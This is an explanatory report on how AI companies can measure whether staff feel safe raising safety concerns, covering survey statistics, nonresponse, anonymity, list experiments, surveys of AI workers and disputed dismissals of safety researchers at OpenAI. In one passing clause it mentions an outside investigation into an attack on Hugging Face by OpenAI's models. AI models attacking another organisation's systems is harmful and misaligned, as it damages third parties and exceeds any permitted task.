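His evidence is the order in which people answered. On the first day, slightly under 35% of respondents were dissatisfied, and by the last day, six weeks later, slightly under 27% were. If dissatisfied people are about twice as likely to answer on any given day, fewer of them remain as the survey goes on, and later answers come increasingly from satisfied colleagues. If 20% of all staff are dissatisfied, that ratio of two stays nearly constant throughout the survey. If 34% are, satisfied staff would have to start out as likely to answer as dissatisfied staff and gradually become almost twice as likely, for no evident reason. The same pattern appeared in 2018 and 2023. But the estimate depends on the ratio staying fairly steady, which nobody can check for people who never answered.

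Weighting fails here because it assumes that the people in a group who answered resemble those who didn't. That is false in every group if dissatisfaction makes people answer or fear keeps them silent. Both may well happen, so a company can't tell in advance whether its speak-up index is too high or too low. It could try Auerbach's approach and compare early answers with late ones, but with 120 in each half, only a gap of about 13 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Persuading more people to answer is a better use of effort, since a response rate of 80% would halve the range to 20 points.

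### Whether the items belong together

An index averages several items on the assumption that they measure related things. Internal consistency is the degree to which people's answers to those items rise and fall together, and its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = (k ÷ (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. If the items are unrelated, the variance of people's total scores equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha rises toward 1. For example, if four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is (4 ÷ 3) × (1 − 4 ÷ 10), or 0.80.

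In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues tested a survey on 4,345 staff in 25 American hospitals. They set a minimum of 0.70 for alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related items. Four items on open communication, such as whether staff speak up when someone with more authority does something unsafe, reached 0.83. Four items on staffing and work pace reached only 0.67, but the researchers kept them because the subject is important for patient safety.

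A low alpha in a speak-up index is another reason to report the items separately. Alpha rises with the number of items, which makes a high value less reassuring. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.11 would pass the 0.70 threshold. A questionnaire can also have a high alpha while consistently measuring the wrong thing, such as general contentment with the job.

### Whether a team shares a climate

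Safety climate is supposed to be something that colleagues have in common, but a team's average can hide a split. Researchers check this with a measure of agreement called r-wg, which O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains for a single item:

r-wg = 1 − variance of the team's answers ÷ variance of random answers

An r-wg of 1 means everyone gave the same answer. An r-wg of 0 means the answers vary as much as they would if people picked among the five options at random with equal probability, which would give a variance of (5² − 1) ÷ 12, or 2. Researchers often require an r-wg of at least 0.70 before they treat an average as a shared view.

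The invented company's answers on duties have a variance of 0.92, so r-wg is 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. The split workforce has the same mean of 3.77, but a variance of 2.14 and an r-wg of −0.07. Resetting negative values to 0 is common, but O'Neill points out that this discards information, since a negative value may come from opposing subgroups. A manager would want to know about such subgroups in the split workforce.

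The baseline of 2, the variance expected from random answers, also inflates r-wg. People rarely answer at random and often lean towards "agree", which makes their answers look alike even if they share no opinion. Averaging over several items raises r-wg further. With an average variance of 1.5, which is a lot of disagreement, r-wg is 0.25 for one item, but the multi-item version gives 0.63 for five items and 0.77 for ten. A consultant's report of "strong agreement" on a ten-item scale may therefore be weak evidence that people agree.

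The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares teams with one another:

ICC = variance between teams ÷ (variance between teams + variance within teams)

It is the share of all the differences in answers that goes with which team a person belongs to. Suppose the variance between teams is 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.81. The ICC is 0.10, so 10% of the differences lie between teams and 90% between colleagues in the same team. A related formula shows how reliably an average of n people distinguishes their team from others:

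reliability of a team average = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.10, a team with 12 answers has a reliability of 0.57. It would need 21 answers to reach 0.70, the minimum that Sorra and colleagues set for comparing hospitals. Their open communication items reached 0.78, but with an average of 174 respondents per hospital. These figures suggest that only about 2% of the variation in answers was between hospitals. Differences between wards are often larger, as the hospital survey by Sexton and colleagues found. Even so, a company should calculate its own ICC before it ranks its teams.

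The company needs both the within-team agreement statistic and the ICC. If everyone in every team answers 4, agreement is perfect, but there are no differences between teams for the ICC to measure. Low agreement can also be a real finding rather than noise. For example, eleven members of a team may feel safe while the twelfth does not, because they were punished for objecting to a launch.

### Minimum group sizes

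Companies usually don't report results for very small groups, because readers could guess who said what. The minimum size varies widely. In Derbyshire County Council's *2025 employee survey* (2025) in England, team leaders got a report only if at least 10 of their staff had answered. Answers from smaller teams went into the report for the next tier up. New Zealand's public service survey didn't report results for units of fewer than 100 people, and staff were told this in advance.

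These rules protect respondents, but they can also hide the groups that know most about the risks. At the invented company, all 12 members of the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities answered, and 9 disagreed that they would be comfortable reporting a severe risk. If the other 3 agreed, 25% of the team would be comfortable. Derbyshire's rule would just allow a separate report on the team. At the company's average response rate of 60%, however, there would have been only 7 answers, and the team's results would have been combined with its department's. If the department had 108 other respondents, 81 of them comfortable, adding all 12 team members would give a combined result of 84 out of 120, or 70%, which would hide the testing team's much lower score.

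Hiding one team's score may not keep it secret. If the company publishes the department's score of 84 out of 120 and the other teams' combined score of 81 out of 108, anyone can subtract to find the hidden team's 3 out of 12. To prevent this, the company would have to hide a second team's score as well. A minimum of 10 also doesn't protect people in a team of 10 who all gave the same answer.

For safety staff, it is better to combine small teams by the work they do than by their place in the hierarchy. The testing team could join the security and incident response teams in one group of, say, 28 respondents. This still hides differences between the three, but it doesn't mix them with product engineers who rarely see a dangerous test result. An outside interviewer could also speak to the testers and report only the main themes. Asking the team to waive its anonymity is riskier, because anyone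 who refuses draws attention to themselves.

### Changed wording

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) learned how much wording matters when it revised its hospital safety survey. In a 2017 trial in 44 hospitals, it randomly gave staff either the old or the new version, so any difference in scores had to come from the questionnaire. About 15,000 people completed each version. Sorra and colleagues report that scores on the new version were 17 percentage points higher on average, and AHRQ's *Introducing the New SOPS Hospital Survey 2.0* (2019) describes one group of items that scored 40 points higher. The main cause was that the new version had turned negative statements into positive ones, and many people tend to agree with whatever they read. AHRQ brought negative statements back and ran a second trial.

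Small edits to the survey changed its scores. Sorra's *AHRQ Surveys on Patient Safety Culture Hospital Survey Version 2.0* compares a statement that "my supervisor/manager" seriously considers safety suggestions with one that adds "or clinical leader". Agreement was 75% with the old wording and 80% with the new. Part of that gap may come from a new "does not apply or don't know" box, which by itself raised scores by about two points. Any of these edits could make a score appear to improve by more than most companies achieve in a year.

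When a survey changes, AHRQ suggests running the old and new versions at the same time, but only for hospitals with at least 1,000 staff. At the invented company, each version would get about 120 answers, so a gap of less than about 12 points between them could be due to chance. A company of that size should keep its key items unchanged or start a new series. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) describes a sound way to handle a break in a series. After rewording three questions, the centre published no trends for them and recalculated earlier summary scores without the affected items.

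### Staff turnover

A score can also change because different people are answering. Suppose 80 of the company's 400 staff leave, and their average awareness score was 3.2. If the company replaces them with 80 people who average 4.2, the mean for all staff rises by 0.2, even though the scores of the 320 who stayed haven't changed. This is a serious problem for fast-growing AI companies, where a large share of the staff may have joined since the last survey.

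Survey organisers often remove leavers from the count. A report on NHS England's 2025 staff survey, published by the ambulance service SECAmb (2026), starts with 15,085 questionnaires and excludes 104 people later found ineligible, such as staff who left before the survey closed. This is reasonable, but an engineer who resigned over an ignored warning would be counted in neither the score nor the response rate. A company can ask respondents whether they worked there at the time of the last survey, report those who did separately from those who didn't, and ask people who leave the same speak-up questions.

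### Comparing countries

People in some countries readily choose the extremes of an answer scale, while people in others prefer the middle or tend to agree out of politeness. Suppose that in two offices 70% of staff agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 10% disagree. If everyone who agrees or disagrees in one office does so "strongly", its mean on a five-point scale is 4.2. If nobody in the other office does, its mean is 3.6. Percent favourable is 70% in both, so it is the safer measure here, but it doesn't help if people in one office are more inclined to agree with any statement. Translation can also affect answers, since a word like "concern" can sound much more serious in one language than in another.

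A gap between two offices' scores may reflect a real difference in how safe staff feel, or only a difference in answering style. An engineer in California, for example, may feel safer because she has legal protection that a colleague in London lacks. To check for differences in answering style, the company could ask both offices to rate the same short story, such as one about an engineer whose manager thanks her for a warning and then ignores it. If one office rates her situation as much safer than the other does, the two are probably using the scale differently. Comparing each office with its own earlier results avoids much of this problem.

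### What a published score should state

Government agencies commonly publish survey results as single numbers without any measure of error, as Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, observes, so companies have poor examples to follow. A usable statement is short. For the invented company's item on security, with the three safety teams combined, it could look like this:

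| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | "I would feel secure reporting a severe risk from one of our models." |
| Scale | 1 to 5, reported as the share who chose 4 or 5 |
| Number invited | 400 employees, no contractors |
| Number answering | 240 (60%) |
| Score and margin | 55%, ±4 points if the silent staff resemble the others, 33–73% if nothing is known about them |
| Lowest-scoring group | Safety teams, 9 of 28 respondents (32%) |

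"Number answering" needs a definition, because otherwise a company could quote whichever figure it liked. In the New Zealand survey, 68.5% of staff answered at least the first question, but only 61.9% finished. The company also needs to report how many people answered in the lowest-scoring group, because the lowest of many small groups usually ranks last partly by chance. Its score will therefore tend to rise the next year even if the company does nothing.

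## Whether staff answer truthfully, and what surveys of AI workers have found

Even a fully documented score can be wrong if people don't mean what they answer. Some claim to know a rule because they are embarrassed not to. Others claim to feel safe because they are afraid to say otherwise, which is a particular problem for a speak-up index. The objection can be set out in three steps:

1. People who fear retaliation for raising a concern also fear that the survey could expose them.
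2. People who fear the survey skip it or give safe answers.
3. Therefore the score is least reliable where fear is greatest.

### What fear does to a score

In two hypothetical teams of 100 people each, 80% of those who feel secure answer the survey, and they answer truthfully. Only 40% of those who feel frightened answer, and half of these respondents falsely say they feel secure.

| | Calm team | Frightened team |
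|---|---|---|
| People who really feel secure | 90 | 40 |
| Secure people who answer | 72 | 32 |
| Frightened people who answer | 4 | 24 |
| Frightened people who claim to feel secure | 2 | 12 |
| **Survey result** | **74 of 76 (97%)** | **44 of 56 (79%)** |

The survey overstates security by 7 points in the calm team and by 39 in the frightened one, so the conclusion holds if people behave as the premises assume. But the frightened team still scores lower, so the company would know which team to visit first, even though the survey shows a real gap of 50 points as less than 20.

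The teams are still ranked correctly only because fear distorts the answers in the same way in both. Suppose the frightened team's manager has hinted that he can tell who wrote what, and all 24 frightened respondents say they feel secure. The team then scores 56 out of 56, or 100%, and looks better than the calm team.

### Fear of the survey

Staff often have good reason to doubt that a survey is anonymous. A company may call a survey anonymous when it is only confidential, meaning that somebody could link answers to people but promises not to. This can happen, for instance, when everyone gets a personal link so that the system knows whom to remind. Even without such a link, an answer labelled with a team, a job level and a year of joining may fit only one person. A company needs breakdowns like these to find teams where people are frightened, but they also give people in those teams a reason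 to be careful in their answers.

One insider at a frontier AI developer told interviewers from a nonprofit that even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable. An employee that cautious might well hesitate to answer an HR survey truthfully.

Many AI staff are much less cautious. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people at top AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. But signing a letter about the whole industry with a thousand others is safer than telling your own director to delay a launch. The letter shows that fear is far from universal at these companies, but it is little evidence of how colleagues who are afraid answer surveys.

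### Safe answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. Survey researchers have long found that people admit to more drug use and other things they would rather hide when they fill in a form alone than when an interviewer is present. In some experiments, people also admitted to more in anonymous surveys than in confidential ones, but in others there was little difference. Long assurances of secrecy can make people more suspicious, perhaps because they suggest that the questions are dangerous.

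In much of this research, the participants were students or members of the public, and the researchers had no power over their pay or careers. Employers have that power over staff, so guarded answers may be more common in staff surveys than these experiments suggest.

The evidence that unhappy people skip surveys is weaker. In Auerbach's analysis of American federal employees, dissatisfied staff seemed about twice as likely to answer as satisfied staff. However, employees who are frightened may still not answer, even if angry ones do. Some people may also exaggerate their unhappiness. For example, an engineer who thinks the company should slow down could choose 1 for every item to send management a message.

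The objection is therefore sound for staff who are afraid, but it does not establish that every speak-up score is too high.

### An outside operator

The usual remedy is to have an outside organisation run the survey, keep the individual answers and give the company only totals. This removes the easiest way for a manager to look up someone's answer. It works only if staff believe their answers will stay private, and some will not trust a consultant paid by the HR department much more than the department itself. It also doesn't protect members of a team so small that its total reveals their individual answers.

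A university or nonprofit that surveys a company's staff without the company's help has no staff list, so it can't invite everyone, calculate a response rate or easily confirm that respondents work there. It may, however, seem more independent than a consultant.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people report something sensitive without revealing it. Suppose the invented company splits its 240 respondents at random into two groups of 120. People in one group see four harmless statements and give only the number that are true of them:

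- I have taken part in an incident drill.
- I have changed teams in the past year.
- I have read another AI company's safety framework.
- I have worked at a weekend before a launch.

The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one: "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences."

| Number of true statements | People with the short list | People with the long list |
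|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 32 | 22 |
| 2 | 48 | 42 |
| 3 | 28 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | – | 2 |
| **Mean** | **1.90** | **2.25** |

The harmless statements should apply equally often in two random groups, so the sensitive statement accounts for the difference, apart from chance:

share who kept quiet = mean of the long list − mean of the short list = 2.25 − 1.90 = 0.35, or 35%

If only 15% admitted this when the company asked them directly, the remaining 20 percentage points would be an estimate of the share of people who hide it.

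The drawback is a wide margin of error. The answers have a variance of 0.89 for the short list and 1.22 for the long one, so

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.89 ÷ 120 + 1.22 ÷ 120) = 0.26

The true share could be from 9% to 61%, and the company could not be confident that anyone was hiding anything. Even if all 400 staff took part, the margin of error would be about 20 points, because each person sees only one of the lists. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 6,500 people. The method suits a joint survey of several large AI companies much better than a survey of a single small company.

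A list experiment also requires people to count honestly and to treat the harmless statements the same way whether or not the sensitive one is there. The two people who answered 5 revealed that they kept quiet, because 5 means every statement applies to them. The list should therefore include something harmless that hardly anyone has done. Even well-designed list experiments do not always produce higher figures than direct questions.

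A coin can give a more precise estimate, using a method called randomised response. Each person flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 162 of the 240 (67.5%) say yes. The coin would make about 50% say yes, which leaves 17.5% who said yes truthfully after flipping tails. Only about half the group flipped tails, so doubling that figure gives an estimate of 35% again, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A frightened person may still refuse to say yes when the coin lands heads, and each refusal makes the estimate too low.

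Both methods protect only those who take part. They also can't show how a team as small as the company's 12 testers differs from everyone else.

### People who have left

Departures can raise a speak-up score. At the invented company, 132 of the 240 respondents felt secure reporting a severe risk. If 20 of the other 108 left and nobody changed their mind, the share would rise from 55% to 60%. Those 20 may have been the people with the most to say about why speaking up is unsafe.

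Asking people as they leave would recover some of this. A leaver no longer has to fear a bad appraisal but may still need a reference, and at an AI company may own shares worth years of salary. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose almost $2 million in equity he had already earned unless he signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

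According to The Information, OpenAI has since removed the policy, and whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Such an agreement might not cover a private exit survey, but few departing employees would risk $2 million by assuming so. People leaving companies with terms like these may therefore be as guarded in exit surveys as current employees are in staff surveys.

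Staff who leave and speak out are not typical either. iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarises an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years. He called the company's culture "broken", wrote that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry, and argued that AI developers need safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants.

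Around the same time, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards. That decision is some evidence against Robinson's view, since a company that ignored every safety problem would have released the model. But it doesn't rule his view out, because a company can catch a problem in one model and still handle warnings from staff badly. A survey of current staff and people who recently left could show whether many of them agree with him.

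### Surveys of people who use AI at work

The best-documented survey on speaking up about AI covers companies that use it. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* reports research by Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses. It found that 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but 30% of employees said that fear of retaliation made it feel unsafe to tell their own company when an AI tool did something harmful or unethical. It also found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased.

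HRreview describes the 2,400 respondents as British, but Writer's announcement of what appears to be the same survey lists the United States, Britain, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists Australia instead of Ireland and the Benelux countries. Half the respondents were senior executives and half were employees who used generative AI. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026.

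Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees surveyed as "non-technical", so their answers are relevant to a bank or retailer that has bought a chatbot, but not to the engineers who build one.

The contrast between 90% and 30% makes the executives look more mistaken than they are. The 90% is the share of executives who said that employees were comfortable, not their estimate of how many employees were. If 70% of a company's staff feel safe, an executive who says that employees are comfortable is right about most of them. The 30% is the more useful figure. It represents about 360 people, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. A company where three in ten staff fear retaliation has a problem even if its executives are right about the majority, so an executive's impression is a poor substitute for asking the staff.

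The survey also suggests that employees will tell outsiders things that could get them into trouble. When asked by Writer and a research firm, 35% of employees said they had entered confidential company information into public AI tools, and 16% said they used AI systems their employer had banned. Some employees presumably still hid what they had done, so the true figures may be higher.

Staff may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the same survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Someone who reports that a new tool gives biased answers may worry about being seen as one of those employees.

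### Surveys of staff at AI developers

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report that described significant worries among staff at the leading AI companies. Evidence that staff are worried does not show whether they feel able to tell anyone, and little research has addressed that question. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) calls original research on AI whistleblowing scarce.

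The most careful attempt to fill the gap is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect employees in AI. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, and it is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes 5 minutes and an optional extension takes another 10. The questions cover awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them.

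AIWI tries to reduce the fear of exposure. It uses no cookies, does not record IP addresses and makes every question optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. It advises people to use a personal device on a private network. It also promises not to rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to exaggerate in either direction.

Anonymity makes it harder to keep out impostors. To check that respondents work at these companies, AIWI controls where it recruits them, asks seemingly trivial questions that only an insider could answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses. These checks should catch careless impostors, but probably not a determined former employee. The survey page promises "no metadata collection", yet its FAQ says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The monitoring may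 be harmless, but the contradiction could lead a frightened engineer to abandon the survey.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The survey will not have a normal response rate, and people who already know and trust a whistleblower organisation will probably be overrepresented. The results could still show which barriers matter most to respondents, but a figure such as "40% fear retaliation" would not describe the whole workforce.

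For now, the group's earlier interviews with insiders are the closest substitute. The group found that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected using the official channels to lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. The group also interviewed the insider who felt uncomfortable asking about procedures. A few quoted remarks can't show how common a view is, but they are another reason for a survey to ask about milder forms of retaliation.

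Some insiders avoid internal channels. AIWI has identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also tracked the outcomes for six whistleblowers who gave their names. One still works for the company involved, and another won a legal case but cannot find work.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much more dramatic figure from an October 2026 poll. Movchan Agency, a PR agency, found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

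The headline uses the word "safety", but the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once said nothing about a colleague's inflated accuracy figure would count among the 82%. The question also appears to cover a person's whole career, so it would produce a far higher number than one about the past four weeks, the period used in the hospital questionnaire SUPS-Q. In the same poll, 72% supported a pause on AI capability, which could mean that worry is widespread or that worried people were more likely to answer. Without the sample size and details of how the agency recruited people, companies should not use the 82% as a benchmark. The reasons for silence are more useful, because a company can ask about blacklisting and loss of equity in its own survey.

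### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had parted with the three safety researchers who later wrote to its oversight bodies, because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently posted about AI safety in public. They dispute the company's explanation:

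- Mikita Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the reasons a pretext.
- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He says that he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, one of the two organisations that carried it out, and that he received no details and nothing in writing.
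- Jasmine Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work and says that she could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo from a research leader, who wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

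Koch and two others point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed an accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, and the timing alone does not establish a motive. OpenAI has not published evidence for its account, and outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

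This is common in disputes about retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Staff inside the company may not know much more about such a case than the public does, but they still have to decide what it means for them.

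### The next survey

On 11 September, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. A staff survey that week would probably have recorded him as confident about speaking up. Three weeks later he was no longer on the staff, so a later survey could not have recorded whether he had changed his mind.

The effect on the remaining staff depends on which account of the dismissals they believe. Those who think the dismissals were punishment for speaking up may feel less secure about raising any concern. If they say so in the survey, the score will fall, which will be a sign that the survey works. If they are too frightened to say so, the score may stay the same or even rise, since some of the most outspoken people have gone.

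The response rate could help distinguish a calm workforce from one that is afraid to answer. Suppose the calm and frightened teams in the earlier example are the same 100 people before and after a disputed dismissal, and the number who answer falls from 76 to 56. If every frightened respondent claims to feel secure, the score rises from 97% to 100%, but the company can still see that 20 fewer people answered. People also skip surveys because they are busy, so the company could compare the response rate with that of a harmless survey from the same month, such as one about the office canteen.

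Staff who believe OpenAI's account may feel as free as before to report a dangerous test result to their manager. They could still become wary of outside evaluators, because Balesni and Korbak both say they lost their jobs over contacts they regarded as part of their work. A general survey question about raising concerns would not detect this wariness, so the next survey at any AI company that admits outside evaluators should include a separate item, such as "I know what I am allowed to tell an outside evaluator, and I would feel safe telling them."

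## Whether culture scores predict accidents and misconduct

Even truthful answers may not give early warning of harm. Researchers have tested this mostly with workplace injuries, but also with the operating records of nuclear plants and misconduct in banks. Groups with better scores tend to have fewer accidents, but the link is modest, and accidents also lower scores. There is very little evidence that any score predicts disasters.

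### Safety climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The studies came from industries such as mining, manufacturing and health care. The paper's correlations show how closely survey answers are related to safe behaviour, such as following procedures, and to accidents. A negative correlation with accidents means that higher scores go with fewer accidents.

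| What the survey measured | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, averaged over a group | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Safety climate, as one person sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 |

These figures are corrected for noise in the answers, so a company would see slightly weaker links in its own data. Suppose a company ranks 200 teams by safety climate and splits them in half. With a correlation of −0.39, roughly 63 of the 100 low-scoring teams would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 37 of the 100 high-scoring teams. With −0.14, the numbers would be about 54 and 46, which is little better than chance.

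Scores therefore predict accidents better for groups than for individuals. One reason is that luck largely determines whether a particular person gets hurt in a given year, and luck partly averages out over a group. However, the group figure comes from only six studies, while the individual figure comes from 27 samples with more than 27,000 people.

Knowledge is the part closest to what a risk-awareness score measures. It had the strongest link with safe behaviour, but its link with accidents was too weak to distinguish from chance. Only three samples, totalling 461 people, covered both knowledge and accidents. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.12, so the result doesn't rule out that knowledge prevents accidents.

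### Answers from the same person

Another weakness of the high correlations with behaviour is that, in the studies of individuals, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents were self-reported. For example, in *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, Morrow, Marmet and Barnes-Farrell (2009) asked 421 railway maintenance workers about both their employer's safety climate and their own behaviour in one survey. Someone who is content with the job, or wants to look good, may give favourable answers to both sets of questions.

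This can create a correlation where no real link exists. If contentment is the only thing that the two answers have in common, then

false correlation = (correlation of contentment with the climate answer) × (correlation of contentment with the behaviour answer)

If the answers to two survey questions each have a correlation of 0.6 with general contentment, they will have a correlation of 0.36 with each other even if nothing else connects them. A company that asks staff whether they feel able to speak up and whether they follow the safety framework, and then reports that the answers are correlated, may have measured little more than general contentment.

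For accidents, by contrast, self-reports do not seem to inflate the link with climate scores. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between individual climate scores and accidents in medical or official records, against −0.13 for accidents that people reported themselves, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Self-reports may weaken the link because people forget some accidents.

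### Injuries that lower the score

Most researchers assume that a poor climate leads to injuries. But a worker who has just watched a colleague break an arm is also likely to give the company a lower score. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two possibilities by checking which came first in each study:

| Order of measurement | Studies | Groups | Correlation |
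|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate first, injuries afterwards | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |
| Injuries first, group climate afterwards | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |

Injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. They also report that an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, with −0.33 when climate came first and −0.22 when injuries did, although it mixed individual and group data. Influence probably runs in both directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

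Almost all the evidence on individuals comes from studies that counted injuries before they measured safety climate. Beus and colleagues found 32 results of that kind and only one study, of 49 workers, that measured climate first. A low score from an individual may therefore reflect an accident that has already happened.

Several other findings affect how a company should read its own scores:

- Prediction faded with time. The longer the period over which researchers counted later injuries, the weaker the link became, perhaps because the climate had changed in the meantime.
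- The perceived commitment of managers to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries, at −0.30.
- The link with later injuries was −0.24 in studies that counted minor injuries too, but only −0.08 in studies limited to the more serious ones that US employers must report. The second figure comes from just two studies with 50 groups, so it shows mainly how little anyone knows about serious injuries.
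- Results varied so much between workplaces that in some of them the true link could be zero or even reversed.

Some surveys also seem to predict injuries because they ask how dangerous the job is. When roofers say their work is risky and later have more falls, their answers reflect the danger of roofing rather than their employer's culture. Beus and colleagues found such items in half of the questionnaires that contained questions unrelated to climate, and concluded that these items made the link between climate and injuries look stronger. An item such as "The model I work on could cause severe harm" would do the same in an AI company's survey, because the answer depends on the model rather than the company's culture.

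Unreported injuries can hide a real link between culture scores and accidents. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A site where workers are afraid to report injuries can then look safer on paper than one where they report freely, just as a team that files no concerns can. Underreporting could explain why groups in the meta-analysis with better communication about safety later had slightly more recorded injuries (a correlation of 0.19), but with only 96 groups the result could also be chance.

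Newer work has not settled these questions. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, call safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes", but they cite the same generation of meta-analyses to support this. Their own meta-analysis examines what creates a safety climate.

### Nuclear power plants

Injuries are a poor stand-in for severe accidents, since a plant can prevent falls and still run its reactor badly. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, therefore compared survey scores with how well US nuclear plants operated. They surveyed a random sample of staff and long-term contractors in the summer of 2010 and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites (97% of those in operation), an average of 46 per site.

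The final survey had 60 items, which people answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers grouped items whose answers rose and fell together and found nine factors:

- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- priority of safety over production
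- quality of training

They then compared each site's mean score with 11 measures of performance, first for 2010 and then for 2011. These are eight of them, with an asterisk where chance alone is an unlikely explanation:

| Performance measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Complaints from site staff to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
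| Inspection findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Degree of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall score correlated about as strongly with the 11 measures a year after the survey as in the year of the survey, with an average correlation of −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Individual results are much less certain because there were only 63 sites. For a measured correlation of −0.27, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49. Some of the measures are also judgments by inspectors who were looking for signs of weak culture, so they overlap with the survey in the same way that inspection ratings overlap with the NHS speak-up index.

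A correlation with next year's record can arise without any early warning. A plant that had many shutdowns in 2010 may well have had many in 2011 too, and its staff may already have known about the first ones when they answered. A better test is whether the score adds anything to the previous year's record:

added correlation = (r₁ − r₀ × s) ÷ √((1 − r₀²) × (1 − s²))

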